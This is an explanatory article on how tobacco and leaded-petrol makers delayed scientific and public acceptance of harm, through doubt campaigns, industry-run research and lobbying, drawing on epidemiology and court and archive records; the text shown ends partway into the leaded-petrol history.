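# Industry influence and delayed scientific consensus in tobacco, energy and AI risk research

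## What does it mean for an industry to delay a scientific consensus?

During the twentieth century, companies that sold cigarettes, leaded petrol and fossil fuels paid for research on the harms of their own products, chose many of the questions it addressed, withheld some results and disputed outsiders' findings. In each case, decades passed between the first serious evidence of harm and any effective regulation. Historians, epidemiologists and philosophers of science have tried to work out how much of that delay the companies caused, and how. A newer question is whether research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) could follow the same pattern, since a handful of companies build the systems that researchers need to examine.

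A scientific consensus is broad agreement, among the researchers who work on a question, that the evidence has established a finding. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), convenes expert groups to judge which substances cause cancer, and its rules for these groups define consensus as broad agreement "but not necessarily unanimity" (IARC, 2019). An industry delays a consensus when its actions cause researchers to reach it later than they otherwise would have. That earlier date can't be observed, so every claim about delay rests on an estimate of what would have happened without the industry's involvement.

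### Three intervals

Researchers take time to get from the first strong evidence to scientific consensus. More time passes before there is perceived consensus, meaning that the public, journalists and officials believe researchers agree. It then takes further time for legislators to pass a law or consumers to change their behavior. An industry can lengthen any one of these three intervals without lengthening the other two.

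Velanol is a hypothetical solvent that manufacturers start adding to carpet glue in 1940. In 1970 a study finds that carpet fitters get a certain liver cancer more than three times as often as other workers. If nobody interferes, researchers reach consensus in 1980, most officials and newspapers know about it by 1985, and a ban follows in 1990. The makers of Velanol could change that history in several ways.

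| What the makers do | Scientific consensus | Perceived consensus | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 |
| Withhold the health records of their own workers | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 |
| Advertise the views of a few dissenting scientists | 1980 | 2000 | 2005 |
| Lobby legislators about jobs and costs | 1980 | 1985 | 2005 |

Suppose a company delays a ban on a cancer-causing solvent by fifteen years. It could do this by withholding records, advertising or lobbying, and someone who knew only the date of the ban couldn't tell which method it had used. In this example, only withholding records delays a scientific consensus. The advertising leaves the researchers' agreement intact but makes outsiders doubt it. This is called manufacturing doubt, which means creating or exaggerating uncertainty to postpone acceptance or regulation. The lobbying delays the ban even though everyone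 knows that the solvent causes cancer. Real companies tend to use several of these methods at once, and a government may ban a substance while researchers still disagree about it.

Climate change shows how much the public can underestimate a scientific consensus. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, reports a survey of 1,068 American adults in April 2026. Only 54% said that most scientists think global warming is happening, and 25% thought that scientists disagree a lot. Studies of scientists have found that 90 to 100% agree that humans are warming the planet.

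Misleading material can widen that gap quickly. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which some participants saw a discredited petition, supposedly signed by 31,487 American scientists who rejected man-made climate change. Those participants then estimated agreement among climate scientists to be about 7 and 9 percentage points lower than the comparison groups did. Their support for action was only about 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale, and in the smaller experiment that difference could be due to chance. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested accurate information with 10,527 people. Telling participants that 97% of climate scientists agree made their estimates considerably more accurate, but did not directly raise their support for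 public action. Changing perceived consensus may therefore have little effect on support for policy, at least over the span of an online experiment. A thirty-year campaign could have a different effect, but nobody has tested one experimentally.

### Evidence without experiments

The surest way to learn whether Velanol causes cancer would be a randomised trial, in which researchers assign workers by lottery to use it or avoid it, then wait to see who develops the disease. The lottery spreads every other cause of cancer evenly, on average, between the two groups. But such a trial would be unethical with a substance that might kill people, and *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* adds that chronic diseases take too long to appear for it to be practical. Animal experiments help, but a result in mice may not hold in people. So epidemiologists, who study disease in populations,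 mostly observe people whose exposure they did not control.

Hewson and Stuart (2025), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2*, distinguish the two most common study designs by where the researchers begin. A case-control study begins with the disease. If 60 of 100 patients with the liver cancer had worked with Velanol, against 30 of 100 similar people without the cancer, the odds of exposure are 60 to 40 among the patients and 30 to 70 among the others. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.5. A cohort study begins with the exposure. If 70 of 10,000 fitters develop the cancer over thirty years, against 20 of 10,000 other workers, the relative risk is 70 divided by 20, or 3.5. Carazo-Díaz and Prieto-Valiente (2025) explain in *Estudios Caso-Control* that the two measures are close when a disease is rare, affecting fewer than about 10% of people.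 A case-control study is useful in such cases because it can give nearly the same answer without following workers for thirty years.

It has weaknesses of its own, though. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, which the European Union's food safety authority wrote for its own assessments, warns that cancer patients may remember their past exposures differently from healthy people, even when the exposure had nothing to do with the cancer. A cohort study that records exposure in advance avoids this problem but is slow. Some cancers appear more than 20 years after first exposure, so IARC does not count a follow-up much shorter than 30 years as evidence that a substance is harmless. Part of the time between first evidence and consensus is therefore spent waiting for results, even when no company interferes.

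Confounding is a deeper problem for both designs. A confounder is another factor that affects the disease and is associated with the exposure. EFSA gives the example of elderly people with high vitamin D levels, who do better on tests of physical function. Vitamin D may be helping them, or the fitter ones may spend more time in the sun, which raises their vitamin D.

Confounding can inflate a relative risk, but only up to a limit. Suppose that heavy drinking triples the risk of the liver cancer, and that 80% of carpet fitters drink heavily but only 20% of other workers do. Even if Velanol were harmless, the fitters' average risk would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 times that of someone who does not drink heavily, and the other workers' would be 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 times. The study would therefore show a relative risk of 2.6 / 1.4, or about 1.9. Researchers can correct for this by comparing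 fitters who drink heavily with other workers who do, if they have records of who drank. But drinking alone could not produce the observed relative risk of 3.5, because the ratio would be only 3 even if every fitter drank heavily and no other worker did. This is why epidemiologists trust large relative risks more than small ones.

A critic can always answer that some stronger, unmeasured factor explains the rest. The critic may be right, since EFSA accepts that researchers can rarely record and account for everything that influences a disease. Many such disputes are ordinary science. Hewson and Stuart mention two large datasets on sugammadex and neostigmine, drugs that reverse muscle relaxants after surgery. Analyses of the two datasets produced different results on which drug better prevents lung complications, probably at least partly because they handled confounding differently.

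### How much proof is enough

Because some doubt always remains, someone has to decide how much to tolerate. A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before scientists accept a claim or officials make a rule. IARC's working groups call the evidence from human studies "sufficient" when they can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence, and "limited" when a causal interpretation is credible but they cannot rule those out. Both categories depend on a judgment about how much confidence is reasonable. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider when deciding whether an association is causal. Teachers have since turned the list into a checklist, but *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* objects that Hill never claimed it was one.

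Reports from 1964 and 1982 for the US Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, illustrate the standard that committees apply in practice. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) pooled the case-control studies available for each report. In 1964 the odds ratios were 5.43 for lung cancer and 4.52 for cancer of the larynx, and the committee called smoking a cause of both. The odds ratios for cancers of the oesophagus and bladder were 2.38 and 2.28, and the committee did not call smoking a cause of either. By 1982 the figure for the oesophagus had risen to 3.11 and researchers had added studies of tissue from autopsies, and the new report called smoking a cause of oesophageal cancer. It still did not call smoking a cause of bladder cancer, which had an odds ratio of 2.02, although 16 of the 18 studies had found a link.

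Smoking does cause all four cancers. Neither report set a threshold of 3, and six verdicts are too few to prove that the committees used one. But the verdict on oesophageal cancer took eighteen years and the one on bladder cancer took longer, and a demanding standard accounts for at least some of that delay. Parascandola and colleagues accept that criticism from the tobacco industry may have made the committees more cautious in general. They doubt that it explains why the committees judged smoking to be a cause of lung cancer but not of bladder cancer.

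This gives anyone who wants delay a reason to push for a higher standard of proof. A company can do this without disputing any data, by persuading people to ask for one more study. A group of leading American epidemiologists and statisticians objected to such demands in 1959, writing that it would be a novel doctrine for science never to assess what was known until the last piece of evidence came in. Officials may also reasonably act on weaker evidence than scientists require, because waiting causes deaths if the suspicion is correct. IARC leaves that choice to governments and recommends no policies.

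### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

A conflict of interest is a tie, usually financial, that gives a researcher or institution a stake in the result. It describes a person's position and implies nothing about their conduct. A toxicologist paid by Velanol's makers has a conflict of interest even if every study they publish is impeccable. Bias is anything in a study's design or conduct that makes an association look stronger or weaker than it is. Fraud is deliberate deception, such as inventing or altering data. A study can be badly biased without any fraud, and without the researchers noticing.

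The 1964 committee had two studies from the American Tobacco Company that found no excess deaths in its heavily smoking workforce. The company's researchers had compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, so almost any workforce would have looked healthy by comparison. They also did not know which workers smoked. The committee set both studies aside for these defects and never asked who had paid for them, though Parascandola and colleagues think a committee today would probably ask.

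IARC now asks everyone it may invite to declare their employment, consulting, research funding and public positions, and publishes a summary about two months before each meeting. Experts with a serious conflict of interest may join the discussion if the group needs their knowledge, but they do not write about the cancer data or take part in the verdict. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical manufacturers, objects that IARC admits scientists from outside universities and research institutes only as observers, apparently because it believes their employers give them a conflict. The objection has some merit when the people who know a product best all work for its maker.

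### How outsiders can tell that researchers agree

A consensus has no official date, so outsiders rely on proxies. Governments and medical bodies convene expert committees. Reviewers count the positions taken in published papers, and Većkalov and colleagues report that this method puts agreement on human-caused climate change between 97 and 99.9%. Pollsters ask researchers directly, and sociologists have inferred agreement from citation patterns, as in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010).

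Even a single method can give different dates for the consensus. An American study group that included members of the main cancer and heart organisations declared in 1957 that smoking was, beyond reasonable doubt, a cause of lung cancer. Britain's Royal College of Physicians reached the same conclusion in 1962, and the Surgeon General's committee followed in 1964. The choice among these dates changes the measured delay by up to seven years.

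Dating a scientific consensus by a government committee's report gives a later date because of how governments choose the members. Surgeon General Luther Terry started with a list of about 150 scientists who had taken no public position on smoking. Medical associations, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade body, could strike out any name before he chose ten members. This process made the committee hard to attack, but it also excluded the people who had done the research. The committee's report probably marks the point at which denying the consensus became difficult, some years after the consensus had formed.

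### Company papers as evidence

Historians know an unusual amount about the tobacco companies because they can read the companies' files. Each side in an American lawsuit may ask to see the other's internal documents, according to a WHO guide to the tobacco papers. The tobacco companies' documents ranged from scientists' memos and lawyers' letters to invoices and copies of cheques. In 1994 the University of California, San Francisco, also received a leaked box containing several thousand pages of documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. A paralegal at a law firm that represented the company had copied them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Documents*. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reports that litigation has since made more than 47 million pages public.

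Internal documents like these are good evidence of knowledge and intent, because a dated memo can show what a company's scientists had found and what its managers planned to do about it. But *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, a study of British American Tobacco's files, cautions that an email may be open to several interpretations, or may reflect one manager's ambition rather than the company's view. The study still rates such documents above interviews, in which executives tend to give self-serving accounts.

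The archives are also incomplete. Companies destroyed some documents and withhold many others as confidential legal advice. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* notes that they often use this label to keep papers private. Firms that nobody sued hardly appear. The absence of a damning memo is therefore weak evidence of innocence, and an industry that has faced many lawsuits will look worse in the archives than one that has faced few.

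It is harder to show that an industry's efforts had an effect than to show what it intended. In 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, how to assess tobacco products that might be less harmful. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the … Institute of Medicine Report*, traced the tobacco companies' response through about 1,000 company documents. A law firm for Philip Morris compiled reports on every committee member, consultants suggested ways to gain access to the process, and lawyers vetted the science that the companies submitted. The companies were pleased with the 2001 report, but Tan and colleagues conclude that the documents cannot establish that these efforts shaped it, since the institute might have reached the same conclusions without them. To show that the efforts changed the outcome,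 a historian needs a comparison from outside the documents, such as a similar committee that the companies never approached.

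## What did tobacco companies do when cigarettes were linked to cancer?

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some pathologists thought that doctors had merely become better at diagnosing the disease. Others suspected car exhaust, tarred roads or cigarettes, all of which had become more common over the same years. In February 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funding body, held an informal conference on the question, as *Medicine and the Public* recounts. That year the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill planned a study to test these suspicions.

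### The evidence, 1950 to 1954

Doll and Hill both smoked, and they expected exhaust or road tar to be a more likely cause of lung cancer. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had diseases other than cancer. Hospital social workers questioned all of them in detail about their smoking. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. These counts give an odds ratio of 14, meaning that the odds of having smoked regularly were 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer. Doll and Hill did not print this ratio because the methods for calculating and interpreting odds ratios did not yet exist, as Thun points out in *When truth is unwelcome*.

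The odds ratio is fragile because it rests on two non-smokers, and two more would have halved it. The rise in risk with the amount smoked was better evidence. Doll and Hill tentatively estimated that people who smoked about 3 cigarettes a day had 6 times the risk of non-smokers, rising to 26 times at 20 a day and 49 times at 35 a day.

Doll and Hill also checked whether their interviewers, who nearly always knew which patients had cancer, might have pressed them harder about smoking. They looked at 209 other patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers too, but their answers matched those of the patients without lung cancer. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing the disease.

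A few months earlier Ernst Wynder, a medical student in St Louis, and Evarts Graham, the head of surgery at his university and a heavy smoker, had published a similar American study. Among 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers and 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Among other male hospital patients, after an adjustment for age, 14.6% were non-smokers and 19.1% smoked more than 20 a day. These percentages imply an odds ratio of about 13 for smoking, although Thun puts the study's relative risk at nearly 7. A confounder would have had to be extremely strong to produce even the lower figure. Three more case-control studies that year also linked smoking to lung cancer.

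Many doctors remained unconvinced. Most of them smoked, and few had seen a case-control study. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated to publish a smaller case-control study until it received Wynder and Graham's, which had an eminent surgeon's name on it. Doctors also wanted evidence that something in smoke could cause cancer. To look for it, Wynder, Graham and their assistant Adele Croninger built a machine that smoked cigarettes and collected the tar. They painted the tar on the backs of mice three times a week. In one experiment, 44.4% of 81 mice developed skin cancer, according to the Becker Medical Library's *The Great American Smokeout*.

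The Argentine researcher Angel Roffo had produced tumours with tobacco tar two decades earlier, but critics objected that he had burned the tobacco at unrealistic temperatures. The new machine removed that objection. In November 1953 Time's *Medicine* column quoted Graham as saying that the experiments had proved "beyond any doubt" that something in cigarette smoke could produce cancer. The experiments had shown this for mouse skin, but they could not establish on their own that smoke caused cancer in human lungs.

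Cohort studies, which do not rely on cancer patients' memories, supplied much of the missing evidence. In January 1952 Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society enlisted 22,000 volunteers, who questioned about 188,000 men aged 50 to 69 in ten states. The volunteers later reported which of the men had died, and Hammond and Horn obtained the death certificates. According to Mendes's *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement*, Hammond and Horn published early, after about 20 months, because they already found the results so clear.

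In June 1954 they announced that heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of non-smokers. They wrote that the associations of smoking with lung cancer and coronary disease "reflect cause and effect relationships". Both men had been heavy cigarette smokers but had switched to pipes by the time they presented the work.

Doll and Hill reported similar findings in 1954 from a cohort of 40,701 British doctors. *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959), a review by the US Surgeon General, gives the results after four and a half years. Lung cancer death rates per 100,000 men were 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers, so heavy smokers were about 24 times as likely to die of the disease as non-smokers. This ratio is uncertain because only 84 men in the study had died of lung cancer. But Hammond and Horn recorded 448 lung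 cancer deaths after 44 months, and men who smoked only cigarettes died of the disease at 10 times the rate of men who had never smoked. In both cohorts, men who had quit were less likely to die of lung cancer than men who kept smoking.

### The companies organise

The heads of the main American cigarette companies met in December 1953, a few weeks after Graham's remarks appeared in *Time*. They took advice from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John W. Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The companies would pay for research, give prominence to scientists who doubted the link, and present the question as an open controversy.

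They announced the plan in January 1954 in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million people. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco signed it. They told readers that distinguished authorities saw "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that the companies believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also promised to help pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

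The line about distinguished authorities was misleading because some of them thought the hypothesis might well have merit and wanted more research. The promise to pay for research mattered more in the long run because it gave smokers a reason to wait and the companies an answer to every new study.

Americans had begun to smoke slightly less in 1953 and 1954. Consumption then rose sharply and kept rising until the early 1960s, as the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) shows. The advertisement may have contributed to the rise, but it's hard to say how much. The companies were also selling filter cigarettes in those years, and heavy advertising made the filters seem like a technical fix for the problem.

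Some executives probably believed what they told the public. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who represented the industry, later recalled that many officials in 1953 thought the claims about lung cancer would prove false. Several of the companies' own scientists had reached a different view.

| Period | What company scientists wrote internally | What companies told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | A Reynolds chemist, Claude Teague, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical data "tend to confirm" the link with lung cancer. | The president of American Tobacco saw no proof that tobacco had caused lung cancer in anyone. |
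| 1956–57 | Another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, wrote that the company needed a way to remove potentially carcinogenic compounds from smoke. | A Philip Morris executive saw "not one shred of conclusive evidence" for the link. |
| 1958–59 | A British American Tobacco scientist toured North America and reported that all but one of the experts he met thought smoking caused lung cancer. | Lorillard's chairman told shareholders that he believed in "the innocence of our products". |
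| 1961–63 | A Liggett & Myers memo listed cancer-causing materials in cigarette tobacco. | Reynolds told a schoolteacher that medicine had not established a direct causal link with any human disease. |
| 1978 | A Lorillard scientist wrote that the smoking habit "can never be safe". | A Philip Morris booklet stated that cigarettes had "never been proven unsafe". |

Each row pairs a document from one company with a statement from another, so the table doesn't show that any of the speakers was lying. Lorillard's chairman had presumably never seen the British American Tobacco report. The case against Reynolds is stronger because Teague and Rodgman both rose to senior research posts there, and the company still told a school principal in 1990 that scientists did not know what caused the diseases they associated with smoking.

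### The research committee

To keep the promise in the Frank Statement, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. They chose Clarence Cook Little, a prominent scientist, to lead it. His associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from the Sugar Research Foundation, which sugar producers had founded in 1943 to pay for research that supported their position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. The companies picked the members of the scientific advisory board that decided which projects to support, though they described the board as independent. Nobody on the original board was known to favour the view that cigarettes were linked to disease. Two later members received grants from the committee every year they served.

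Little said that the industry would keep funding research until "direct experimental evidence" proved or disproved the charges. It is unclear what could have satisfied him, since researchers could not ethically run such experiments on people. By 1959 he had objected that animals that inhaled smoke had not developed the common human type of lung cancer. But in a 1960 court case he testified that the committee did no animal experiments, because he thought their results applied only to animals, and that it had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. The committee sponsored no epidemiology either. It had therefore ruled out every kind of study that might have shown whether smoking caused cancer, which was the question it had been set up to answer.

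The council spent most of its money on work that had little to do with cigarettes. In a 1989 survey of scientists it had funded, only one in six said their research had anything to do with understanding smoking and health. Much of the unrelated research may have been good.

The companies' law firms also chose and funded projects. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* lists studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of the effects of stress and low-protein diets on health. This is distraction research, meaning sound research that a company funds because it draws attention to other causes of a harm. If stress contributes to heart disease, a lawyer can tell a jury so, giving the jury another reason to doubt that cigarettes made the plaintiff ill.

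Having lawyers run the research also let the companies claim that its results were confidential legal advice. At Brown & Williamson, the legal department controlled who saw internal scientific reports. In 1986 the company's counsel, J. K. Wells, advised that the overseas laboratories of its parent, British American Tobacco, should "cease producing information" that would help people who were suing. A company that follows such advice leaves fewer findings for anyone, including its own managers, to discover later.

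People inside the industry were sometimes blunt about the council's purpose. In 1970 the research director of Philip Morris wrote that the companies were "interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. According to the notes of a 1978 meeting where officials of the major companies discussed the council's future, its main value was in public relations.

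The best-known statement of the strategy is a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the body of fact in the public's mind. The memo fits what the companies had been doing for fifteen years. Its author wanted to influence public belief and did not propose to win over researchers, most of whom had by then accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. This was an attack on perceived consensus, as described in the previous section.

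### Official findings and company replies

In 1957 the MRC concluded that most of the increase in lung cancer was associated with smoking, and that "the most reasonable interpretation" was "direct cause and effect". It said that air pollution might account for some lung cancers and industrial hazards for a few, and added that chemists had identified several carcinogens in tobacco smoke. Philip Morris made its "not one shred" remark the same year, in a speech to a tobacco auction association.

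Surgeon General Leroy Burney said in 1957 that the evidence increasingly pointed to heavy smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and in 1959 he called smoking the principal cause of the increase in the disease. By then Little, speaking for the industry committee, had objected that there was too little definitive evidence for "a simple cause-and-effect explanation" of a complex disease. He could point to a few eminent scientists outside the industry, such as the statistician Ronald Fisher, who doubted the link for their own reasons.

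Britain's Royal College of Physicians went further in 1962. It named smoking as a cause of lung cancer and also asked the government to restrict tobacco advertising, raise tobacco taxes and limit smoking in public places. That year the Tobacco Institute issued a press release about the industry's "special responsibility to help science determine the facts". Reynolds wrote its letter to the schoolteacher in 1963.

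The American report of January 1964 was the most thorough. Health charities wrote to President Kennedy in 1961 asking for a national commission, and Surgeon General Luther Terry formed his committee in response. The committee had seven cohort studies as well as the case-control studies. According to Parascandola and colleagues, the summary result was that smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, with individual studies ranging from 4.9 to 20.2. The committee concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, that its effect "far outweighs all other factors", and that the data for women, though more limited, suggested the same. It also called for "appropriate remedial action".

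The companies kept to their position for another 35 years. In 1968 the Tobacco Institute wrote that there was no scientific proof that smoking was a health hazard. American Tobacco ran an advertisement in the *New York Times* in 1969 calling the case against cigarettes "a bum rap". In 1971 the chairman of Philip Morris, Joseph Cullman, said on national television, "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous". The next year, a Philip Morris vice president promised that the company would stop making cigarettes if they proved harmful. The heads of the companies told Congress in 1994 that nobody had proved that smoking caused cancer. In 1998 Geoffrey Bible, then chairman of Philip Morris, said he did not know whether anyone had ever died from smoking.

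In October 1999 Philip Morris wrote on its website that there was "an overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema, but it did not say that it agreed. A few months later, a shareholder described the website as an admission that smoking causes these diseases. A letter to the US financial regulator on the company's behalf denied that Philip Morris had admitted this.

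### Secondhand smoke

The companies could argue that smokers had chosen to take a risk, but not that a smoker's wife or a bartender had. If other people's smoke was dangerous, governments would have grounds to restrict smoking in offices and restaurants, and smokers would buy fewer cigarettes. As early as 1978, the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the Tobacco Institute that its best long-term remedy was credible medical evidence that passive smoking did no harm.

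In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published the first influential evidence linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer, a cohort study of more than 90,000 non-smoking married women. Those whose husbands smoked 20 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of those whose husbands did not smoke. In 1986 both the Surgeon General and the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease.

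The evidence on secondhand smoke was easier to challenge than the 1950s evidence on smoking, because the relative risks were much smaller. A large European study that IARC began in 1988 found that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer, and that those who breathed smoke at work had a 17% higher risk. A modest difference in diet between smoking and non-smoking households could in principle produce an increase of that size. It was reasonable for scientists to raise such points, but the companies paid people to keep raising them.

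At a UK industry meeting in London in February 1988, Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in key countries, according to notes that Bero quotes. A national coordinating scientist and American lawyers would organise each team, which would review the literature or do research on secondhand smoke "to keep the controversy alive". The same year, Philip Morris, Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which funded studies of indoor pollution, including pollution from many sources other than cigarettes. It played roughly the same role for secondhand smoke as the Council for Tobacco Research had for smoking. Consultants also wrote review articles, and reviewers with industry ties were much more likely than those without to find secondhand smoke harmless.

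The campaign's clearest effect was on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in 1990 was drafting an assessment of the risks of secondhand smoke. Philip Morris designed political and administrative tactics that it called "sand in the gears", and Thomas Bliley, a Virginia congressman allied with the industry, helped carry them out. Landman and Glantz (2009), in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research*, put the resulting delay at two and a half years. The EPA released the assessment in December 1992 and classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen. It never published a technical companion volume that included estimates of deaths from heart disease.

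Not all of that time was necessarily wasted. Bero, who is otherwise critical of the industry, accepts that some of its criticisms were valid and that the EPA improved the report by answering them, though she thinks the volume of comments probably delayed it. The EPA would have needed some time for review and revision anyway, so two and a half years may overstate the delay caused by obstruction alone. Still, the estimate is unusually specific because it runs from a draft to a final report. It measures a delay in official action, since the Surgeon General and the National Academy had already reached their conclusions in 1986.

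Tobacco companies and growers then challenged the assessment in court. A federal judge sided with them in 1998, largely because of the agency's procedures, but an appeals court threw out that decision in 2002.

Philip Morris also tried to raise the standard of proof. In 1993 it helped create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which presented itself as a broad movement against poor science in government and took up many issues besides tobacco. The company also promoted rules for "good epidemiology" under which officials would give little weight to relative risks below 2. Officials who strictly applied this seemingly cautious rule would have dismissed nearly all the evidence on secondhand smoke, however many studies agreed. They would also have dismissed evidence that an exposure raises a risk by 50%, which can kill many people when the exposure is common.

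The tobacco industry also targeted the work of individual researchers. In 1990, Stanton Glantz of the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleague William Parmley estimated that secondhand smoke killed about 53,000 American non-smokers a year, including 37,000 through heart disease. They published the work in the journal *Circulation* in 1991, and the journal later printed three letters criticizing it. Landman and Glantz traced all three letters to the tobacco industry, a connection only one of the writers had disclosed. The Tobacco Institute paid another consultant, the biochemist Joseph Wu, $3,867 for a letter that *Circulation* rejected. Wu had sent drafts to an industry law firm for suggestions. Most readers had no way of knowing that the professors who objected were not independent, so the letters could mislead them about scientific opinion.

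In 1994 the National Cancer Institute awarded Glantz a grant of almost $600,000, part of which paid for research on tobacco companies' donations to state politicians. Philip Morris drew up a plan to question the "credibility" and "integrity" of hostile scientists, and Glantz was the only scientist named in it. The plan included advertisements in other people's names, letters to scientists' deans, and pressure on Congress over public funding. In March 1995 a group that presented itself as ordinary citizens attacked the grant in a newspaper advertisement. The group's leader was also president of a smokers' association that Philip Morris had helped to start and fund.

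Glantz co-wrote the paper describing these events, so he has a stake in how they are presented. But he and Landman drew on about 500 company documents as well as his own files, and other researchers can check the company documents. It's harder to know how many scientists heard about cases like his and decided to study something else.

### The settlements and the 2006 ruling

American states sued the companies in the 1990s to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield settled in 1998 and obtained the release of a huge number of internal documents. That November, the attorneys general of 46 other states and the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which made millions more public. The companies agreed to pay those states about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up several kinds of advertising, including cartoons and most billboards.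 They also had to close the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. These cases ended in settlements, and no court had yet ruled on whether the companies had deceived the public.

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress wrote mainly for organised crime. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the government's favour in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about the diseases that smoking causes, the addictiveness of nicotine, the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes and the dangers of secondhand smoke. She also found that they had marketed to young people while denying it, and had suppressed research and destroyed documents.

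Kessler's orders were much milder than her findings. The government had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but she ordered no such payment because an appeals court had already decided that the law allowed only remedies that would prevent future violations. She barred the companies from making false statements about smoking or using terms such as "light" and "low tar", extended public access to their documents, and ordered them to publish corrections on each subject they had deceived people about. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. The companies kept contesting the wording of the corrections, and the first did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

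## Why did leaded petrol go largely unchallenged for forty years?

Unlike the cigarette companies, the makers of leaded petrol rarely had to answer researchers they didn't employ, because most research on lead poisoning came from a single laboratory that the industry paid for. The physician Herbert Needleman, who later helped to overturn that laboratory's conclusions, writes in *The Removal of Lead from Gasoline* (2000) that from 1926 to 1965 the consensus was that lead was toxic only at high levels and that lead in the air was harmless. This consensus was wrong, but it favoured the companies, so they had little to dispute.

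### From the laboratory to the pumps

In December 1921, researchers at a General Motors (GM) laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped a gallon of petrol from "knocking". Knocking, or uneven burning in the cylinder, limited engine power. GM put the product on sale in February 1923 as "Ethyl", a name that left out the word lead. The next year GM, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to market it.

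*ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) shows from company papers that GM's researchers knew they could prevent knocking without lead by blending petrol with 10 to 20% ethanol. But a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon, and Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, thought it could earn about $36 million a year. In April 1925 he told a meeting of chemists that no other material could prevent knocking.

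Government scientists worried about the additive before it went on sale. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that in October 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". The official whose division would have carried out an investigation objected that it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

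GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 GM had won the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl asked for the right to approve them. The bureau agreed, so Ethyl could block publication of government research on its own product.

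In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers who processed tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Workers had already died at GM's plant in Dayton and at a DuPont plant. Historians' totals for the three plants range from 13 deaths to at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol.

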